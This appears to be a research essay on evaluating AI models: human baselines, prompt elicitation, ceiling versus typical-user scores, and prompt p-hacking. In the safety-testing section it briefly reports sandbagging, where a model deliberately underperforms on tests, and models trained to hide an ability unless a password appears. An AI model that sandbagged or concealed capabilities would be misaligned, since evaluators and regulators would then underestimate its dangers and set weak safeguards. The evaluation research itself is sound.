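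Pay matters because people may not try hard without it. Moghaddam and Honey mention modest incentives as a reason their participants did not score higher. Firestone points out that psychologists reward rats with water and children with stickers, since the same reward would not motivate both. A model needs no reward during a test, but its reasoning setting determines how much reasoning it does on each question, so a fair comparison with well-paid people would at least avoid the lowest setting.

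The choice of participants can change the human baseline more than anything else on the list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about people in general. A claim about doctors requires a sample of doctors, or of specialists if the claim is about the best doctors. Evaluators also select models. In the diagnosis study, o3 was the best of 15 models tested with the plain prompt, so it is arguably fairer to compare its 78.6% with the best physician's 41% than with the physicians' average.

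Repeated testing doesn't work the same way for people as it does for models. The researchers had GPT-4 answer each theory-of-mind question 20 times, starting afresh each time, and averaged the results. A person who answered the same question 20 times would remember the earlier answers. The usual substitute is to test many people once each, but this measures how much people differ from one another, while repeated runs measure how consistent one model is.

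### ARC-AGI-3's human players

The human study for ARC-AGI-3 was an unusually careful attempt to match conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing center in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with part of the data, reports 458 participants. About ten people tried each game.

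Nobody told the participants how to play. According to ARC Prize, people and models got the same short "system prompt" and the same list of available moves, and neither learned that the games were an ARC test. Participants had one attempt at each game, although they could restart the current level. They earned $115 to $140 per session and $5 for each game they finished. This bonus led a few people to rush through the games and abandon hard ones for easy ones, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions.

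People and models still worked under different conditions. People had to stop after 30 minutes, while the foundation stopped a model after five times as many moves as the human baseline for a level. The standard harness discards a model's thoughts but lets it keep written notes, while people could remember their thoughts but had no scratch pad. Neither side clearly had an advantage overall, and the effect of each difference varies by model.

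The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable" by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. Across the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. An average person would therefore score well below 100% on the benchmark.

The score compares the number of moves a model needs on each level with a human baseline, which ARC Prize has changed. At first, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. The foundation found that this rewarded luck, because on at least one level an early choice made without enough information could rule out finishing in the fewest moves. It then switched to the median player. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game.

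Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 14, 20, 25 and 40 moves, and a model needs 28. The score is the square of the baseline divided by the model's moves. Under the old rule the baseline is 14, so the model gets (14/28)², or 25%. Under the new rule the baseline is 20 and the model gets 51%. The foundation estimated, however, that the two changes together raised scores across the whole benchmark by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

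The median covers only the people who completed the level. *ARC-AGI-3* specifies the "upper median", which is the third-best result when four or five people finish. If only two of 12 people finish a level, the baseline is the slower finisher's result, which is still the second-best of all 12. The baseline is therefore stricter on hard levels than on easy ones, and calling it "the median human" is misleading.

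In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels when it could keep its private reasoning. Since the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, beating it is, if anything, more impressive than beating the median of all players.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize cautions that these results measure "the combined performance of the model and its tools", because the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Even with those tools, few members of the public could have written such programs in half an hour, so a fair comparison would need people who can program, with a computer and more time.

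### What is usually wrong with human baselines

Most human baselines come from much weaker studies. Wei and colleagues (not the team behind chain-of-thought prompting) reviewed them in 2025. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the common problems they found included small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Cowley and colleagues had earlier found a claim of superhuman image classification that was based on a single human annotator.

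These findings imply that researchers should recruit enough people from the population the claim is about, give people and models the same questions, and publish a margin of error. The margin of error matters even for a study as large as ARC-AGI-3's. Six of 12 people finished the game TR87, and with so few players, the true share of people who would finish it could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

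Readers also need to know what help the participants had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why. The diagnosis study reports most of this information, so readers can see that its doctors worked without their usual resources.

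A careful human baseline can still mislead if the answer key is wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social and commonsense reasoning. They agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. One benchmark labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

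On such questions, few-shot examples could give a model an advantage that has little to do with social understanding, because they would show how the benchmark's creators tend to label sentences. People who never saw the examples would lose points for giving the ordinary answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which draws on the review by Wei and colleagues, therefore treats a rigorous human comparison as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a claim about a model's ability.

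## Should a score reflect the best prompt or the prompts people write?

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of tasks when a specialist writes the prompts and 60% when ordinary customers do. If a company wants to know how well the model will work for its customers, the specialist's help is a confound that adds 30 percentage points to the score. But a government institute testing what a skilled criminal could do with the model should include that help in what it measures.

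Whether expert help is a confound therefore depends on the question someone is using the score to answer. People use benchmark scores to answer at least three different questions, and each calls for a different way of choosing prompts.

| Question | Prompts to use | Score to report |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most this model can do? | The best that skilled people can find | The highest score, confirmed on held-out questions |
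| What will ordinary users get from it? | A sample of what such users really write | The average over users |
| Which of two models is better under stated conditions? | The same prompt, or an equally thorough search, for both | The difference, together with the conditions |

### Why safety tests aim for the ceiling

Governments and developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, before deciding what safeguards a model needs. The worst mistake in such a test is to miss a capability the model has. If the model fails after an evaluator tries one hasty prompt, the developer may release it with weak safeguards. A determined user could then get it to do the dangerous task by spending weeks on better prompts or giving it extra tools.

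The AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. An evaluator who skips this work is in effect testing a much weaker model. Leading developers accept full elicitation as an aim, at least on paper. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists it among the intentions that their policies share.

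### How hard should evaluators try?

In METR's (2024) example guidelines, evaluators improve the prompts and harness on development tasks before the final test. The score should represent what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", partly because people who misuse a model may change its prompts or train it further. METR hopes a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month.

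METR's method lets evaluators correct a model's easily fixed failures during the test, so the result depends on their judgment. They will overestimate the model if they mistake a real weakness for a trivial one, and underestimate it if they overlook a weakness that a user could easily fix.

AISI adjusts its elicitation to the kind of attacker it has in mind. Attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford, so a model has no single upper limit on what it can do. A lone amateur with a chatbot subscription can't get as much from it as a well-funded group with its own programmers.

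The most formal guidance is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The code is voluntary, and according to the European Commission this chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. They have to minimize the risk of under-elicitation, and also of deception by the model, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. At the least, their elicitation must match two things:

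- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model
- the harness and tools that the company expects the model to have in normal use

According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, which is close to METR's month. The chapter also recommends having enough computing power to repeat runs, and enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

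Neither METR nor the code offers evidence that a month of work gets close to a model's ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and defend such assumptions. They count adequate elicitation among the core assumptions of AI evaluations, and they think that nobody can yet justify many of them well.

### Why the best score found is only a lower bound

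Let 𝒫 be all the prompts that a user with a given amount of skill, time and money could write. For that user, the ceiling of model M is

C(M) = max S(M, P), over all P in 𝒫

Evaluators can try only some of these prompts, so the model's accuracy with the best one they find is a lower bound on C(M). The same applies to harnesses and settings. However, a measured score can exceed C(M) through luck or leaked answers.

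An evaluator can miss a dangerous ability that users later find, because users together try many more prompts. Suppose one prompt in 200 brings out the ability. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts at random has a 78% chance of missing it. If 1,000 users then try one random prompt each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is over 99%.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes an extreme case in which researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability. The paper also notes that people have brought out unsuspected abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

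A token limit can hide abilities in the same way. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) gave models increasing token budgets for each task. About 8% of the tasks in a set of short hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With less than 30 million, no model finished a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops.

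Scores sometimes stop rising as models use more tokens. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, every model leveled off within its usual token budget, so more tokens alone would add little. A better prompt or harness might still raise the scores.

A dangerous ability is therefore easier to establish than to rule out. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, while any number of failures may reflect poor elicitation. One response is to act before a model's score reaches the dangerous level, and the example safety framework from METR (2025) includes such safety margins. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that a failed attempt is also reassuring if the testers are more capable than any likely attacker. Elicitation improves after release, so the post suggests that developers repeat their tests as new methods appear. This works only while the model stays on the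 developer's servers, because the developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A ceiling score can be a poor guide to what ordinary users will get. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of an imaginary patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written ten such cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

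The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search. They collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the full cases and the same questions directly to the models.

| How often the model named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
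| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The participants who consulted these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their own answers. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assigned chatbot. When the models had the full case, they chose the correct level of care 56.3% of the time on average. Their users chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without an assigned chatbot.

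Part of the loss came from what people wrote. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

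But prompting explains less than half of the gap. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full text and about 69% when given a participant's messages, a drop of 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants had trouble picking out the right ones. A better prompt might have drawn a clearer reply, but participants would still have had to judge whether it was right.

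Other differences between the experimental setups also matter. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list. This favors answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.3 on average. They earned a flat £2.25 and weren't ill, so some may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The study took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions when a user leaves something out. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

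An evaluator who wants a score to reflect the prompts people write can't easily avoid recruiting people. The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. The simulated users also struggled with different cases than people did.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Experts in a subject don't necessarily use a model well either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Graders scored every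 part without knowing which group the answer came from.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case, using their own prompt. It scored 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4, though with so few runs the interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

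The researchers had revised their prompt repeatedly, following published advice on prompt design. The doctors got no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had used such chatbots less than once a month or never. It is tempting to conclude that skilled prompting was worth about 16 points to the doctors who had GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as one explanation, but their trial can't confirm it, because much else differed:

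- The doctors wrote the final answers and could ignore GPT-4's advice. When GPT-4 worked alone, its replies went to the graders unchanged.
- The doctors with GPT-4 spent a median of under nine minutes on each case, while the researchers could work on their prompt in advance.
- The scoring rewarded complete written reasoning. GPT-4 can fill in every part of a form without getting tired, but a doctor in a hurry may leave out evidence that seems obvious.

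*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also lists poor prompting as one of three untested explanations for the trial's result. The other two are that doctors stuck to their first impression and that they dismissed correct suggestions.

Two tests would help separate these explanations. The researchers could grade the replies GPT-4 gave to the doctors' own prompts. If those replies were as good as the ones behind the 92%, the doctors' prompting was not the problem. Goh and colleagues kept the transcripts of 22 doctors, so they have most of the material for this test. They could also give doctors a model with an expert's prompt built in. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a follow-up trial, took roughly this approach, using a customized GPT-4 with standing instructions for working with a doctor on a diagnosis.

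Both scores in the original trial are useful, but neither is GPT-4's true score. A hospital that simply gives its doctors GPT-4 accounts should expect something like the 76%. The 92% is better evidence of what GPT-4 could contribute with a well-designed prompt, although it came from cases that clinicians had already summarized.

### Hundreds of ways to give one instruction

Even without prompts from real users, an evaluator can learn more from many prompts than from one. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the versions that changed the meaning. This left about 240 versions of the instructions for each simple word task, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and about 175 for each harder reasoning task. They tested up to 16 open models with every version.

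The wording of the instruction often changed which model ranked first. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in one instruction raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81% but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%.

These are extreme examples, picked from thousands of possible pairs, so the researchers also measured how well the rankings agreed across all the wordings. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank identically under every instruction and close to 0 if the rankings have almost nothing in common. Rankings were fairly stable on the reasoning tasks, where W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, but not on the word tasks, where it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54.

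The size of these effects is a poor guide to current models. The models tested were small and are now several generations old, and the reasoning tasks counted only exact matches with the expected answer. Hua and colleagues later showed how much such strict scoring can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to prompts.

The more lasting contribution is the argument that different users of a score need different summaries. Mizrahi and colleagues propose three:

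- **The maximum** over all instructions suits a company that will build one fixed instruction into a product, since it can choose the best one.
- **The average** suits a developer presenting a new model, because it shows how well the model copes with different wordings.
- **A combined score** suits a platform with many uses, which needs a model that is both capable and steady. It is Max × (1 − (Max − Average)), so a model loses credit if its average is far below its best.

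The choice can greatly change a model's score. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74% with their best prompts, but they scored 17% and 15% when averaged across prompts. A company that had found the right prompt would be happy with either model, but someone who typed the request in their own words would usually get a wrong answer.

The score from a benchmark's original instruction matches none of these summaries. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the original instruction beat the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, although other wordings could do better. A score from the standard prompt may therefore overstate how well a model performs in ordinary use and understate the best it can do.

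### When the best and the average disagree

An invented example shows how the summaries can rank two models differently. Each model answers the same questions with four versions of an instruction:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 55% | 45% | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 78% | 74% | 72% | 76% | 78% | 75% |

Model A's maximum score is 12 points higher than model B's, but B's average is 15 points higher than A's. B also has the higher combined score, 0.76 to 0.63. A company that controls the instruction should buy A and use version 1, while one whose customers write their own instructions should probably buy B.

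"Probably" is necessary because the average weights each version equally, and customers may not write them equally often. Suppose 90% of customers write version 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other three. Model A would then be right 86% of the time and model B 77.6%, so A would be the better choice after all. The two models would be equally accurate if two-thirds of customers wrote version 1.

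The same problem affects the averages that Mizrahi and colleagues report, since GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions and nobody knows how often a person would use each one. An average over paraphrases measures how steady a model's performance is across wordings, but to predict the results users will get, an evaluator needs to know what they type and how often. In the medical trials, users also left out facts, a problem that paraphrasing a complete instruction would not reveal.

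### Better under which conditions?

A researcher comparing two models might only want to know which does better with a short, plain prompt and a fixed budget, rather than how well they perform at best or in ordinary use. This comparison is valid if both models are tested under those conditions and the researcher includes the conditions in the claim. The researcher can also tune a prompt separately for each model, provided that both get an equally thorough search.

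The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring every model's replies by the same criteria, but it says that how strictly to standardize prompts and settings should depend on the test's purpose. It also points out that elicitation need not aim for a model's best performance. An evaluator who studies typical performance still has to check that the prompts and settings match normal use.

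Conditions other than the prompt, such as the token budget, can also change the comparison. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger budget. It estimated the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. At the frontier, this rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Testing with a small budget therefore understates a new model's lead over its predecessors when users can use more tokens.

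The study by Bean and colleagues suggests how a ranking could change between expert and ordinary use. Given the full case, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often and Command R+ least often. In conversation with members of the public, Command R+ named one most often. Its lead was small enough to be due to chance, but a health service that chose a chatbot by the first ranking would have no good reason to expect the same order when its patients used the models.

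## How should a comparison be designed so that it holds?

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know which of two models, A and B, answers more tax questions correctly when its own staff write the prompts. One employee could test both in an afternoon, but the firm couldn't tell how much of the gap in scores came from that employee's prompts. The protocol below takes more work, but each step prevents a particular error. Each step also has its own drawback.

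| Step | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Choosing the question after seeing the answer | Less freedom to report a surprise as the main result |
| 2. List the help each model gets | Mistaking extra help for ability | Record-keeping |
| 3. Fix equal budgets of author time, trials and computation | Searching harder for one model's prompt | A full search for every rival |
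| 4. Write prompts on development questions only | Fitting the prompt to the test | Fewer questions for the final score |
| 5. Have several authors each write for every model | Mistaking one author's skill or habits for a model's ability | Wages, usually the largest expense |
| 6. Freeze the prompts | Adjusting prompts once scores come in | Late discoveries go unused |
| 7. Score on held-out questions | Reporting luck from development | Questions that nobody can reuse for tuning |
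| 8. Report every condition run | Showing only the favorable comparison | A longer report, with some unwelcome results |

Steps 1, 2 and 8 need little more than careful records, so even an evaluator who can't pay for extra authors can follow them.

### Before anyone writes a prompt

The claim should name the models, the kind of question, the people who write the prompts and how much effort they may spend. It should also specify whether the firm cares about each model's best score or its typical score.

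The firm should decide in advance how large a lead would matter. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, call this an indifference margin. With a margin of two points, the firm needs evidence that A leads by more than two points, which is harder to get than evidence that A leads at all. Two points might be the smallest gain that would justify switching models.

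The list of help covers instructions, few-shot examples, tools, token limits, reasoning settings and the number of attempts. If people take the test too, their instructions, practice and pay belong on it. The list should also name the company that runs each model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has a lower limit on input length.

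### Equal effort

An evaluator can limit the hours prompt writers spend, the number of prompts they try, and the computation used to test them. Equal limits on one don't guarantee equality in the others, so it is safest to cap all three and report how much of each the writers used.

Researchers have tried several ways to equalize budgets when comparing prompt optimizers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reran a rival optimizer, GEPA, with the same number of model calls as its own method, which was 16,700 on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. GEPA still generated more candidate text there, about 70 million characters to the new method's 46 million. That difference favored GEPA, so it doesn't explain the new method's win on the benchmark.

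*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) counts completed attempts at individual questions instead. It runs its own method, Forge, to the end, then limits the other methods to Forge's total. Forge therefore can't win by making more attempts, but the budget is whatever Forge needed. A method that improves slowly but eventually scores higher would lose. Testing at two or three budgets would reveal this.

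Equal hours don't cancel out an author's earlier experience with one of the models. The firm can choose authors who know neither model well, or balance A's regular users with B's. As in any crossed design, half the authors should start with A and half with B.

A comparison should test both models during the same period, because the scoring can change over time. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, the scores from one benchmark's judge model shifted by about 0.2 between two sessions in August, eight times the gap between the paper's new method and a competing method on the same benchmark.

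### Questions the authors never see

The International Network recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets: a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. It considers tuning on the questions used for the final score to be among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small benchmarks. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond is about 50 questions, so a measured accuracy of 77% would have a standard error of six points. If A and B disagree on a fifth of the questions, the firm needs about 1,400 held-out questions to measure the difference between them with a standard error of 1.2 points.

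Held-out questions also become development questions if a developer sees the score, adjusts the prompt and asks for another test. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its official tests for iterative development. It also monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a change in that gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

A good result on held-out questions applies only to the task those questions come from. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, tuned prompts scored an average of 7.1 points higher than the starting prompt on their own task but 0.3 points lower on four others. The firm therefore couldn't assume that prompts tuned on tax questions would help with audits.

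Nobody may edit a prompt after the first held-out score, even to correct an obvious slip, so the evaluator needs to decide in advance how to handle faulty prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows how much this decision can affect the results. Four prompts for MMLU gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of the replies. With the fifth prompt excluded, differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

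Messing excluded the fifth prompt because all versions had to request the same answer format. This makes sense in a study of wording, but the firm wants to know what its staff can achieve. Staff sometimes forget to specify a format, so the firm should keep a prompt that doesn't specify one in the main result.

### Choosing prompts as a form of p-hacking

P-hacking, or reporting only the analysis that came out significant, works because some tests come out significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist will produce at least one false positive 64% of the time.

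An evaluator can do the same with prompts. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, but A's lead varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of three points. An evaluator who prefers A tries 20 prompts on both models and reports only the one with the largest lead. Messing gives the expected inflation as

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

where K is the number of attempts, the Zs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation between attempts. For 20 attempts the first factor is 1.87, so A will appear to lead by about 5.6 points.

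This lead, found with one of 20 prompts, may persist on held-out questions, as may a lead from a developer's one-sided prompt search. Readers therefore need to know about the other 19 prompts. Across all 20, the average lead is close to zero.

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, describe the same problem in research that uses language models to analyze data. They coined the term PARKing, "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", for changing prompts until the output fits a hypothesis. Their paper is an opinion piece without an experiment, and its main advice, to avoid language models for most data analysis, doesn't help researchers who want to test the models themselves. But they also recommend registering prompts and procedures in advance and documenting any later changes, which applies equally to benchmarks.

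Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a benchmark, the plan would include the claim, the prompts or the procedure for producing them, the scoring rule, the exclusions and the main calculation. The evaluator can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones came later.

Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet. With a released model, a researcher can privately search for a prompt that gives the desired result, register it, and then run the study as if for the first time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering the experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterward.

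Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to decide whether people or AI wrote peer reviews, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models compared two consecutive days of a person's food diary and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as false if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

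The false result disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven false results on the last model before registration disappeared on the first eligible model released afterward.

Some of these false results were probably due to chance. Each diary test had only 100 pairs of days, and tossing a coin for each pair would pick the second day at least 53 times in about three tests out of ten. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about prompts that really bias a model, since those might carry over more often. The wait would at least be short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

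The firm can't wait for a new model, because its claim is about A and B. It can ask outsiders to write the held-out questions and withhold them from the firm until it has registered the prompts. This guards against lucky prompts, but not against a prompt that someone privately chose because it suits A. To prevent that, the plan must also specify who writes the prompts and how they choose which ones to submit.

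### Ten authors or twenty prompts?

If one employee writes every prompt, more prompts can't reveal whether A's lead depends on that employee. The standard error of the lead shows how much this matters. Suppose a authors each write k pairs of prompts, and each pair has one prompt for A and one for B. Then

SE = √(σ_author²/a + σ_prompt²/(a·k) + SE_questions²)

Here σ_author is the standard deviation of A's lead across authors, σ_prompt is its standard deviation across pairs by the same author, and SE_questions is the standard error from the sample of questions. With example values of 4, 3 and 1.2 points respectively, the table shows the three terms under the square root and the resulting standard error for several designs.

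| Design | Authors | Prompts | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author, 20 pairs | 16 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| One author, 20 pairs, unlimited questions | 16 | 0.45 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Ten authors, two pairs each | 1.6 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 1.9 |
| Twenty authors, one pair each | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 1.6 |

Suppose A leads by four points. If one author writes all the prompts, the lead is less than one standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 12. If ten authors write the same total number of prompts, the lead is about 2.1 standard errors, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7. Even an unlimited number of questions would hardly narrow the interval for the single-author design.

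An evaluator who uses only one prompt author can easily miss the problem, because one author's results contain no information about differences between authors. The evaluator would leave out the first term, get a standard error of 1.4 and conclude that A leads by nearly three standard errors. That standard error is correct for the claim that A does better when this person writes the prompts, but not for a claim about the firm's staff.

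In its February 2026 report on statistical models, AI 800-3, NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The second has more uncertainty.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The authors are a random sample of the people the claim is about, and they work independently. If they share tips, ten authors provide less information than the formula assumes.
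- Each author's pairs are separate attempts. Twenty light revisions of one prompt would count as little more than one.
- Both models answer the same questions under every pair, and all three figures describe the difference between the models. A prompt improvement that helps both equally therefore cancels out.
- The effects of authors, prompts and questions add up, so no author's prompts are unusually good for particular questions.
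- The standard deviations are known. Estimating them from ten authors raises the cutoff for significance from 1.96 to about 2.06 standard errors, so a four-point lead only just passes.

Twenty authors with one pair each would give a smaller standard error than ten authors with two pairs each. But the firm would have to recruit and train twice as many people, and with one pair per author it couldn't separate differences between authors from differences between prompts.

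The single-run design could also mislead on a short test. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), a single output per prompt can make random variation look like an effect of the prompt. Most of this variation averages out across 1,400 questions, but with 50 questions the firm should run each prompt several times.

Romanou and colleagues' brittleness scores can't supply σ_prompt, because they include switches that cancel out over a whole benchmark, and the formula needs only the variation that shifts the total.

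Messing derives a longer formula of the same kind, with terms for judge models and repeated runs but none for authors. Messing also shows what goes wrong without the formula, using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. With 2,000 matches scored by one judge model using one prompt, intervals that should have contained the correct value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. Adding matches made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value.

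Messing also reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line work, using results for 17 models in six harnesses. The fit between model and harness shifted scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these shifts are independent, the gap between two models varies by about five points from harness to harness, close to the four points assumed for the firm's authors. The leaderboard's published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing accounted for uncertainty from the harness and the choice of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

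### A hundred prompts for the price of two

The firm's 20 pairs of prompts and 1,400 questions require 56,000 answers. In 2024 Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, a way to estimate how a model's score varies across many prompts without running every prompt on every question. It works with templates, which are prompts with a gap for the question:

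1. The evaluator chooses a pool of templates and a budget of answers.
2. The software picks which template to use with which question, so that each template and each question comes up about equally often.
3. From the answers, it estimates a quality θᵢ for each template and a difficulty βⱼ for each question. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).
4. It uses these estimates to fill in the missing combinations, then averages over the questions to get a score for each template.

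For example, a template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 2. Educational testers use the same equation to compare students who answered different questions. More elaborate versions of PromptEval also use the template's text to predict its quality.

On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. For a single subject, 200 answers, less than 1% of all template-question combinations, were enough to estimate the median well. Estimating the extremes took more answers.

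It is doubtful that the 95th percentile shows what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, which is how Polo and colleagues suggest reading it, because software generated their templates. For MMLU, they varied the layout with a method like the one Sclar and colleagues used, and for the other benchmarks they used paraphrases from the study by Mizrahi and colleagues. The 95th percentile is roughly the score of the fifth-best template out of 100. A skilled author might add a method for solving the problems, which made the largest difference in the Blocksworld experiment, but no percentile can reflect that effect if none of the templates includes such a method.

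The equation also describes such prompts poorly. It assumes that a better template improves the chances of a correct answer on every question, but a rule about dividing by 2, 3 and 5 helps only with questions about primes. The 5th percentile, which the researchers suggest for users unfamiliar with prompting, is a poor guide to those users' prompts too. Real users leave out facts, while a template with an awkward layout still includes the complete question.

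PromptEval doesn't require automatic templates, and the researchers leave open how to choose the pool of prompts. The firm could use its authors' prompts instead and collect fewer than 56,000 answers. People would still have to write the prompts, and the saving would be smaller with 20 prompts per model than with 100.

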